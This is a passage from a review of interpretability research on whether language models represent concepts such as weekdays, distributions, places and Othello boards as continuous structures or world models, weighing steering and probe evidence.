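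The researchers also worked backwards, choosing a path along the answer curve and searching for activations that would produce it, starting from a straight line. For weekdays, the resulting path matched the activation curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for the straight line. They conclude that both curves reflect the same conceptual structure.

These results show that the curve is a better route between days than a straight line, but they are weaker evidence about the stretches between days. To measure the correlation for weekdays, Wurgaft and colleagues added four points between each pair of days on both curves, and no prompt had produced any of those points. The answer curve between Monday and Tuesday is also a spline, so answers close to it aren't necessarily answers the model would give to real text. The result for ages is better evidence because the model answered with 91 different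 ages and the researchers added no points.

The steering comparison was also uneven. The researchers changed only 64 dimensions of each prompt's activation on the curved path, but replaced the whole activation on the straight path. Some of the straying may therefore come from losing other information about the prompt. They also averaged the answers over 16 prompts, which could hide sudden changes. If the answer to each prompt switched abruptly from Monday to Tuesday at a slightly different point, the average would still change gradually.

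Bhalla and colleagues also steered by interpolating smoothly between averages, such as the one for "Wednesday", and took the effect on the output as evidence that manifolds matter causally. The same caution applies, since moving along a path can change a model's output from one day to the next even if the points in between have no meaning of their own.

### Seven stable regions

In *Spokes, not a Ring* (October 2026), Gupta and colleagues directly tested the gaps between concepts. They built the curve the same way but moved activations along it much earlier in the model. Their main prompts were sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." They changed the activation at the day's token in layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B and measured the effect at the full stop in layer 28 and on the next-word probabilities.

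Equal movements along the curve hardly changed the output near each day but changed it a lot between days, so a plot of the total change looked like a staircase with seven steps. The unevenness grew from layer to layer, so it didn't arise only when the model converted its last activation into words.

They also measured sensitivity without moving the activation any distance, using the Jacobian, a table of how fast each number in the later activation changes as each number in the earlier one changes. Suppose each activation had two numbers. If a small change to the first earlier number changes the later numbers by 0.3 and 0.4 times as much, and a change to the second has no effect, the four rates are 0.3, 0.4, 0 and 0. The Jacobian's size is the square root of the sum of their squares, here 0.5. It summarises how strongly the later activation responds to small changes in any direction. For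 Llama-3.1-8B, the table has nearly 17 million rates.

Earlier research found that activations from real inputs tend to sit on plateaus where small changes have little effect. Low sensitivity at a position therefore suggests, but does not prove, that the model normally uses it. Around the weekday ring, the size of the Jacobian, which measures this sensitivity, had seven minima, one at each day. These minima extended towards the centre and beyond the ring, like the spokes of a wheel.

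The next table gives the sensitivity between days divided by the sensitivity at the days, so 1 means no difference:

| Direction of the nudge | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| A random direction outside the ring's subspace | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions together (size of the Jacobian) | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

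The large effect is along the ring. The minima in the Jacobian's overall size are shallow in Llama-3.1-8B, with a difference of only 12%, and nearly absent in GPT-2 XL. This pattern is consistent with seven separate states, but the overall size alone would be weak evidence for them.

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the high sensitivity between days could come from the spline, which would pass through unused space if activations for in-between values followed a different route. But they argue that this would also be a reason to distrust fitted curves. They also say that nobody yet knows what causes the plateaus, or whether low sensitivity is a reliable sign of positions that real inputs produce.

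### The discreteness of the words

English has seven names for days and none for a point between two of them. A model about to choose one of those seven words might produce seven steps for that reason alone. To limit this effect, Gupta and colleagues used ordinary sentences instead of prompts that ask for a day. Where they measured the output, the weekday tokens had only 2% of the probability, compared with 74% in the questions that Wurgaft and colleagues used.

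They then gave the weekdays zero probability by setting the scores of 14 tokens (each name with and without a leading space) to minus infinity, and measured how the remaining probabilities changed. The effect was much weaker, but the seven peaks remained. Random sets of 14 tokens followed the same pattern. The tokens with the most regular sevenfold pattern were not names of days, and their output vectors were no more similar to those of weekdays than random tokens' were. The choice of a weekday as output therefore amplifies the steps but doesn't fully explain them.

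This control concerns the output, but the input is also discrete. The model reads one of seven day tokens, and after two layers the activation at that token probably still depends mostly on which day it is, so separate states are unsurprising at that stage. A stronger test would check whether context moves the activations into the gaps between days in later layers.

### Looking for something in the gaps

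Points between weekdays might represent times of day. Gupta and colleagues used sentences that named a day and a clock time, covering 22 different hours. The largest principal component mostly followed the hour, and the next two contained the ring of weekdays. 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside the plane of that ring.

The remaining 0.2% shifted the days in the direction Engels and colleagues had seen, with early times closer to the day before and late times closer to the day after. But the shifts were at most 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days. If each day took up an equal seventh of the circle, about 51 degrees, a shift of 6.3 degrees would correspond to about three hours. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

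An intervention supported the same conclusion. After "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", the model predicts an hour. If points between Wednesday and Thursday on the ring represented late Wednesday, moving the activation towards Thursday should make the predicted hour later. Moving it halfway to a neighbouring day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. Moving it equally far along the early–late direction, which lies outside the ring, made the predicted hour 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. The model therefore represents and uses time of day, but not through position on the ring.

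Points between two days might also represent doubt about which day is meant. The researchers used sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" and varied how strongly the wording favoured one day. As the two days became equally likely, the activations at the full stop in layer 28 moved towards the centre along one day's spoke. Their average distance from the centre fell by 21–27%, while their angle from the nearest spoke hardly changed. When the wording favoured the other day, most activations lay along that day's spoke. Five other kinds of wording, including percentages, gave the same pattern.

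Averaging could easily hide this pattern, because the average of two clusters lies in the gap between them even if no single activation does. The clusters were clearest for pairs two or three days apart. In the five alternative wordings, neighbouring days were too close together to separate cleanly. The evidence about doubt is therefore weakest for neighbouring days, which matter most because they are the pairs on either side of each gap.

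Wurgaft and colleagues found a compatible result in Llama-3.1-70B. When the questions involved adding larger numbers of days, up to 20, the model became less certain, and the activations for each range of numbers formed a separate ring. Uncertainty again varied along its own dimension rather than between the days.

Finally, Gupta and colleagues studied 32,799 excerpts of ordinary web text, each 16 tokens long and ending in a weekday. At first the gaps between days seemed full, because activations for the same day had a typical scatter of 0.65 times the ring's radius and neighbouring days were only 0.90 times the radius apart. To find out why, the researchers replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other six days and subtracted the average of the seven activations. The scatter fell to 0.23, and seven separate clusters appeared. The preceding text had shifted all seven days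 together without rotating the ring.

In this test, time of day can rarely affect the activation at the weekday, because English usually puts the time after the day, as in "Monday night", and Llama-3.1-8B reads from left to right. Its activation at "Monday" can't reflect a "night" that comes later. But activations at later tokens don't seem to fill the gaps between weekdays either. At those tokens, the ring shrank to about a tenth of its size, and the day was mostly hard to read from the activations.

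### Why the layer and the prompt matter

The two groups' measurements agree where their set-ups match. Gupta and colleagues also saw smooth changes when they moved the activation at the answer's position in layer 28. They saw steps when they moved the activation at the day's token in layer 2, using the same questions as Wurgaft and colleagues.

The day's token specifies the day in the question. The last token comes to hold the answer, and changing its activation has no effect until about layer 18. Wurgaft and colleagues chose layer 28 so that the model would have finished computing the concept, but this leaves only four layers before the output.

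Near the output, a smooth transition between two concepts is weak evidence that the points between them mean anything. Suppose that only two answers are possible and that moving the activation from Monday to Tuesday changes the log odds of Monday evenly from 4 to −4. The probability of Monday then falls smoothly from 98% through 88%, 50% and 12% to 2%, even if the midpoint means only that the two words have equal scores. Steering in an early layer is a harder test, because the later layers can push an in-between activation towards one day or the other.

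Setting a late-layer activation to the point halfway between Monday and Tuesday changes the model's output systematically. But in early layers that point lies in an unstable region. Neither the time of day nor uncertainty about the day moves the model's activations there. The evidence favours seven separate states arranged in a circle. Their order can still matter, since neighbouring days are closer together and the model confuses them more often.

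### A quantity with real values in between

A model can represent a continuous quantity even though all its inputs and outputs are separate tokens. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B lists of whole numbers drawn at random from a bell-shaped distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched that distribution. Its belief about the distribution therefore has a mean and a spread, and both can take any value within a range.

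The researchers varied the mean from 300 to 700 in steps of 50 and kept the spread (standard deviation) at 100. The activations formed a smooth curve. Varying the spread with the mean fixed at 500 gave another curve, roughly perpendicular to the first. Similar shapes appeared in other Llama models and in two other model families. A point between the activations for means of 300 and 400 has an obvious meaning, because a list with a mean of 350 produces such a point.

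The probe results also support continuity. The researchers trained a probe for each mean and found that they could estimate the probe for 350 from those for 300 and 400. There would be no reason to expect this for unrelated categories such as cats and raccoons. A probe trained to separate two neighbouring means became less accurate further along the curve, as expected if the curve bends.

Steering shows what the bend does. To move the belief from a mean of 300 to one of 500, a researcher might take the average activations for 300 and 700 and go halfway along the straight line between them. Sarfati and colleagues found that this produced roughly the right mean but far too wide a spread. A calculation shows how that could happen. If the output became an equal mixture of the two original distributions, its mean would be 500, but its spread would be

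√(100² + 200²) ≈ 224

because each original mean is 200 away from 500. Following the curve kept the spread much closer to 100.

A position off the curve can still have a meaning. When the numbers in a list switched abruptly from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, the mean of the model's belief adjusted quickly, but the spread first widened and took about 300 tokens to return to normal. The model's own route between the two beliefs therefore passes through greater uncertainty, as the straight path does. A straight path may lead to a belief that the model can hold, but not the one the researcher wanted.

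Like Wurgaft and colleagues, Sarfati and colleagues steered close to the output, so their steering results don't show whether earlier layers treat the curve as continuous. The stronger evidence is that real lists produce activations at many positions along the curve. The mean curve and the spread curve also don't describe every belief, since adding a step along one to a step along the other didn't reproduce the activations for lists with the corresponding mean and spread.

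Wurgaft and colleagues also tested a continuous quantity, the position of a car in a valley, using a small network that predicts video of the car. Moving the network's activations along the curve for the car's position produced images of the car climbing smoothly, while moving them in a straight line produced blurred or ambiguous images. They report a correlation of 0.99 between distances along the activation and output curves, but this is weak evidence because they calculated the output probabilities from distances between the same activations. The images are better evidence because the network generated them.

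### Tests for colours, years and places

Gupta and colleagues say that weekdays may be especially likely to form separate states, and they leave colours for future work. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) provides some evidence from images. It tested vision-language models, which process pictures and text, on a series of 11 images that changed from yellow through orange to red. The representations moved steadily from one end to the other instead of grouping by colour word. But images can change by tiny amounts, so a language model that reads only colour names might behave differently.

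A good test needs a concept with real values between the points used to fit the curve, such as years rather than weekdays. Researchers could fit a curve through every tenth year and check whether the years they left out fall in the right places on it. They could then steer the model along the curve from 1950 to 1960. If the curve represents time continuously, 1955 should become the most probable answer at the midpoint. If the points in between are only blends, the probability of 1950 should fall as that of 1960 rises, without 1955 ever becoming the most probable.

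The same test would work for other concepts, with different complications:

| Concept | Values to leave out | Result that would favour continuity | Main complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | Colour codes for shades between the fitted ones | The model describes the intermediate shade | Plateaus at common colour names |
| Years | The nine years between each fitted pair | The model predicts the missing year and what happened in it | Similar activations for years that share digits |
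| Places | Towns between the fitted cities | The model gives facts about the area in between | Sudden changes at national borders |

The midpoint between Paris and Berlin is near Cologne. A model with a continuous map should treat the point halfway between its representations of the two cities as western Germany and estimate its distance from other cities correctly, whereas a model that represents only countries should treat it as simply French or German.

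The benchmark from Appapogu and colleagues samples points between the averages for neighbouring values, but it doesn't distinguish points that have their own meaning from points that only reproduce a neighbour's. If a point between Monday and Tuesday always produced "Monday", the benchmark would still count that as a mention of the concept.

As a second test, researchers could measure sensitivity at the values left out of the fit. Sensitivity minima only at the fitted values would suggest that the curve misses the true route between them. Minima at every real value, including those left out, would suggest many separate states, as with weekdays. Roughly constant sensitivity along the whole curve would favour continuity, provided that researchers steer in an early layer, while the model still has most of its computation to do.

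## What would count as a world model

Researchers use the term "world model" in different ways, so they could disagree about whether a language model has one even if it placed the midpoint between Paris and Berlin in western Germany. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), people apply the term to systems that predict how a situation will develop, to video generators and to learned simulators. Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, 2025) require only objects with positions in three-dimensional space, and leave out distances and rotation. Kori and Russo (*A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, 2026) also want a world model to capture the interactions that determine how a system changes.

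A static map inside a language model would meet Tehenan and colleagues' definition of a world model but not Kori and Russo's. Experiments can show what a model does with the structure in its activations, but not which definition is right. Researchers set three different requirements for what a model must do with that structure.

### Reading, using and predicting

The weakest criterion for a world model is that researchers can read the structure of the world from the model's activations. Probes that predict latitude from activations show that language models meet this criterion. Static word embeddings also meet it, though the predictions from them are less accurate.

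A stricter standard requires the model to use this structure for different tasks. If a model represents where Lisbon is, that representation should affect its answers about distances, climate and time zones. Llama-3.1-8B comes close to meeting this standard with numbers, since the same 28 neurons help it add months, hours and plain numbers.

The strictest requirement is that the structure supports predictions about changes and about cases the training text doesn't cover, such as how long a flight from Lisbon to Madrid would take if Lisbon were in Norway.

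Decoding a relation from a model's activations can be weak evidence of a world model. Tehenan and colleagues gave a Llama-3.2 model prompts such as "The cup is above the table", and a linear probe identified the spatial relation almost perfectly. But the probe could have done this by detecting the word "above". The arrangement of the relation vectors is better evidence. Within a few principal components, the vector for "above and right" nearly matched the sum of the vectors for "above" and "right", with an average cosine of 0.99 across such diagonals. In the full activation space the average was only 0.40, so the sum accounts for a small part of the full diagonal vectors. Tehenan and colleagues also report steering evidence that the model uses the low-dimensional subspace.

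### Marcus's objection to the map

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, accepted Gurnee and Tegmark's results but rejected their conclusion. His central point was that "correlations aren't causal, semantic models". People often mention Dallas and Austin together in sentences about Texas, so what they write about a city correlates with where it is. In his view, a system can pick up that correlation without having a map it can reason with. In *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, his example of an explicit world model is the record a video game keeps of its characters, their locations and what the main character is carrying.

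The published map put some North American cities in the Atlantic. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom Marcus consulted, suggested asking the model how far one of these cities is from a correctly placed one. If the model used this map, its answer should contain the same error, and Davis bet "very long odds" that it would not. He also objected that the map treats longitude as a straight scale from −180 to 180 degrees, with no sign that the two ends meet.

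The objection about longitude concerns the probe more than the model. Gurnee and Tegmark chose that scale when they fitted the probe, and Tiblias and colleagues later found that a sphere fitted cities better than a flat map. The probe may also have caused some of the errors in the Atlantic. A model could therefore fail Davis's test and still have a map, though passing would be good evidence of one unless the model had confused two places with the same name. Chen and colleagues came closest when they moved Tokyo's activation towards Buenos Aires, but they measured the effect on countries, not distances.

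Part of the dispute is again about what the word "model" means. Gurnee and Tegmark say that their maps and timelines are not a dynamic causal model, so the remaining question is whether a static map counts as a model.

### Maps, orreries and simulators

In the recorded talk *Language Models as World Models*, Jacob Andreas (2024) explains what would count as a world model by comparing three models of the solar system, including an orrery and an N-body simulation. An orrery is a mechanical device that moves small planets around a sun when someone turns a crank. An N-body simulation computes how every body pulls on every other.

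| Model | A question it can answer | A question it can't answer |
|---|---|---|
| Map | How much farther from the Sun is Saturn than Mercury? | Where will the planets be in three weeks? |
| Orrery | When is the next eclipse? | What would the orbits be if Earth and Mars swapped places? |
| N-body simulation | What would the orbits be if Earth and Mars swapped places? | Few about motion, but it takes far more computation and setting up |

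For Andreas, being a model is therefore a matter of degree, which depends on what questions a user can answer with the model and how much work that takes. In August 2024 he placed language models between maps and orreries, and thought they moved higher only with tools or written intermediate steps. To illustrate their limits, he described an edit that made a language model name Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, as head of Apple. The edit did not change the model's representation of Google to match. Andreas compared this to cutting out a piece of a map and pasting it elsewhere, which leaves the rest of the map unchanged.

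Andreas's own experiments looked for simple simulation. A language model read instructions for pouring and mixing coloured liquids, and a linear probe tried to recover the contents of each beaker. The probe was right for about 76% of beakers, compared with 63% for a baseline that assumed nothing changed. A later study argued that a model could get most of this accuracy by remembering what the text had said about each beaker, for example that someone had emptied it, though such shortcuts did not quite match the probe's accuracy. Andreas doubts that there is a sharp line between a very good model of how words depend on each other and a simulator of the situation they describe.

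### A board that the network has to compute

Marcus also conjectured that ChatGPT could not reliably report how many white bishops were left 37 moves into a chess game. Researchers have used a smaller network and a simpler game to test whether a model can form an internal record of the board by learning to predict moves.

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. The training data were 20 million games of random legal moves, written as lists of squares such as E3, D3, C5, and included neither the board nor the rules. There are far too many possible games for the network to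 memorize.

Lisbon's location is the same in every text, but an Othello disc can change colour many times in one game, and the list of moves never states its colour. Averaging static vectors for the moves could reveal which squares are occupied, because discs never leave the board, but not the discs' colours, which depend on the order of the moves. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) adds that whether a move is legal depends on the whole board, not on any simple feature of the previous move.

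In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, computer scientist Melanie Mitchell writes that the original Othello-GPT study didn't impress her. Linear probes worked badly, and only nonlinear probes recovered the board, with about 98% accuracy. A nonlinear probe is powerful enough to compute the board from a compressed list of moves. Neel Nanda and colleagues then relabelled the squares as "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead of "black", "white" and "empty", and linear probes reached 99.5%. When they changed the activations to represent a different board, the network's predictions changed to moves that were legal on that board, so the network uses its board representation, at least for predicting moves.

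### Many local rules

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 interim report by Jennifer Lin, Jack Schonbrun, Adam Karvonen and Can Rager, examines how the network computes the state of the board. They found rules tied to particular squares. For example, if a player has just placed a disc on A4, and B4 and C4 are already occupied, one rule marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers correct the error.

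Other neurons detect patterns that make a move legal. Othello has 1,036 such patterns, and for 75% of them, a single neuron in one of three layers detected the pattern almost perfectly. Switching off a pattern neuron in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the matching move by 1.5% on average and hardly affected other moves. Lin and colleagues conclude that Othello-GPT probably combines many independent rules, though they can't rule out that it also has a single compact algorithm.

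Mitchell wants a world model to be causal, abstract, easy to use and relevant to the system's tasks. She accepts that Othello-GPT's representation of the board is causal and relevant, but thinks no one has shown that it is abstract or easy to use. For example, rules about squares A4 and B4 would not carry over to a 10 × 10 board. She compares the network to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the planets' positions by adding circles to circles. She concludes that strong evidence for abstract world models in language models is still lacking.

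Readers of the interim report reasonably objected that a conventional program for finding legal moves also makes many local checks. If a machine ran all the checks at once, they would look to an observer like unrelated rules, even though a short program had generated them. Working out the board move by move can also take 60 sequential steps, and Othello-GPT has only eight layers, so many parallel rules may be close to the best it can do. Whether the rules count as a world model then depends on whether they share a short description, such as one rule repeated at every position on the board.

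Othello-GPT computes the board using the local rules, so they also don't count against the finding that it represents the board. But they make it doubtful that the network could handle unfamiliar cases. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reports that the network trained on random games gives illegal moves little probability, although this rises to 7.1% by move 58. It also describes a 2024 study by Vafa and colleagues of a version trained on championship games, which could predict a move after one opening and reject it after another that led to the same board. When the researchers replaced even a small share of that version's moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid.

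### How a model learns a new task

A probe shows what a trained network contains. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, instead test what a network falls back on when it has to learn something new from a few examples. For Othello, they gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained the network further on 100 labelled sequences of moves. They repeated this 100 times with new labels and compared the network's predictions m for other sequences, x and x′:

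treating the same board alike = P(m(x) = m(x′), given the same board)

keeping different boards apart = 1 − P(m(x) = m(x′), given different boards)

They rescaled both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. They also tested networks on a simpler problem, in which a walker moves left or right along a line of five positions. The table compares networks first trained to predict moves against networks that started from random weights. The LSTM is an older design that reads a sequence one step at a time.

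| Network | Walker, same position alike | Walker, different positions apart | Othello, same board alike | Othello, different boards apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, random start | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, trained on moves | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, random start | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, trained on moves | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

Learning to predict moves improved the LSTM's performance on the walker task. In Othello, it didn't help the transformer treat move sequences that lead to the same board alike, and it made the transformer worse at distinguishing different boards. Vafa and colleagues found that networks tended to group boards with the same legal next moves. When they trained one network to output the board, it often produced the wrong board, but one with the correct legal next moves, so it had kept enough information about the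 board for its original task of predicting moves.

The test is hard to pass because its labels are random. Two boards that differ by a single disc get unrelated labels, but a network that stores the board square by square would represent them similarly. A low score for keeping boards apart could therefore come from a network that does represent the board. Boards with the same legal moves probably resemble each other in other ways too, which could explain some of the grouping. The results are consistent with a network that uses its representation of the board to choose moves but doesn't readily reuse it for other tasks.

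Vafa and colleagues also trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sets of planetary orbits. It predicted positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet and searched for a formula that matched its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The search produced a different wrong formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law.

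The formula was still wrong when Vafa and colleagues repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass. They ran this test because the transformer might have failed the first time for lack of information. A planet much lighter than its sun follows nearly the same orbit whatever its mass, so the orbit doesn't reveal the mass that Newton's formula requires. In Andreas's terms, the transformer works more like an orrery than a simulator, though it can handle solar systems it has never seen.

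### Whether statistics and world models exclude each other

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, holds that a network that learns text well is learning about the world. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, also by Mitchell, quotes him as calling text "a projection of the world". For example, neighbouring towns share roads, employers and weather, so people mention them together. The distance between the towns helps cause the word statistics, so a network that learns the statistics also learns about the distance. Karkada and colleagues' latent-variable model of the months works the same way, with the time of year as the common cause.

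The opposing argument is that a system can learn from a corpus that contains information about the world without forming a model of the world. Marcus cites a joke by the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati about Google Search, where the number of results can correlate with physical facts, though no one thinks the search engine has a model of physics. Tree rings similarly carry information about past rainfall because rainfall helped cause them, but a tree has no model of the climate.

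Both arguments can be right, because the first is about where the structure comes from and the second is about what the system does with it. Othello-GPT learned only from sequences of moves, but it computes a board and uses it. Static embeddings contain a rough map that nothing uses. So a language model could still have a world model even if its map came from word statistics, but reading a map from its activations isn't enough to show that it has one. Barenholtz asks researchers to report how much better a language model does than static embeddings, and whether its advantage is different in kind or just a finer sorting by country.

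The factual disagreement is narrower. One side expects a language model to use something like a position, from which it can work out many answers. The other expects it to use many separate associations between places and words. These views predict different results in at least four experiments:

| Experiment | If the model uses positions | If it uses only associations |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for distances from cities that the probe misplaces | Errors in the answers match errors on the probe's map | The errors are mostly unrelated |
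| Move Seville's activation to Barcelona's position | The stated distance to Marseille falls from about 1,160 km towards 340 km, and other distances change to match | Catalan topics become more likely, but distances don't change consistently |
| Teach a label for French towns within 300 km of Strasbourg, then test German cities | Stuttgart gets the label and Hamburg doesn't | Stuttgart and Hamburg get similar labels |
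| Describe an invented island 2,000 km due east of Lisbon | A probe fitted to real places puts it near Sicily | The probe puts it near Portugal |

The first experiment applies Davis's test to many cities so that a few confused names don't decide the result. The Seville experiment stays within one country, so a feature for "in Spain" can't produce the predicted change. Llama-2-7B is a reasonable candidate because its activations contain some order within countries, but averaging out the probe's errors would take many interventions of this size.

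The Strasbourg experiment applies the method of Vafa and colleagues to geography. Researchers should run the same test on static embeddings, since regional vocabulary might separate southern Germany from the north. In the island experiment, a language model could answer correctly by working out the geometry in the text it writes, without using the positions it has learned for real places. Researchers would have to check the island's activation before the model writes anything, then move that activation to see whether the model's answers about nearby countries change.
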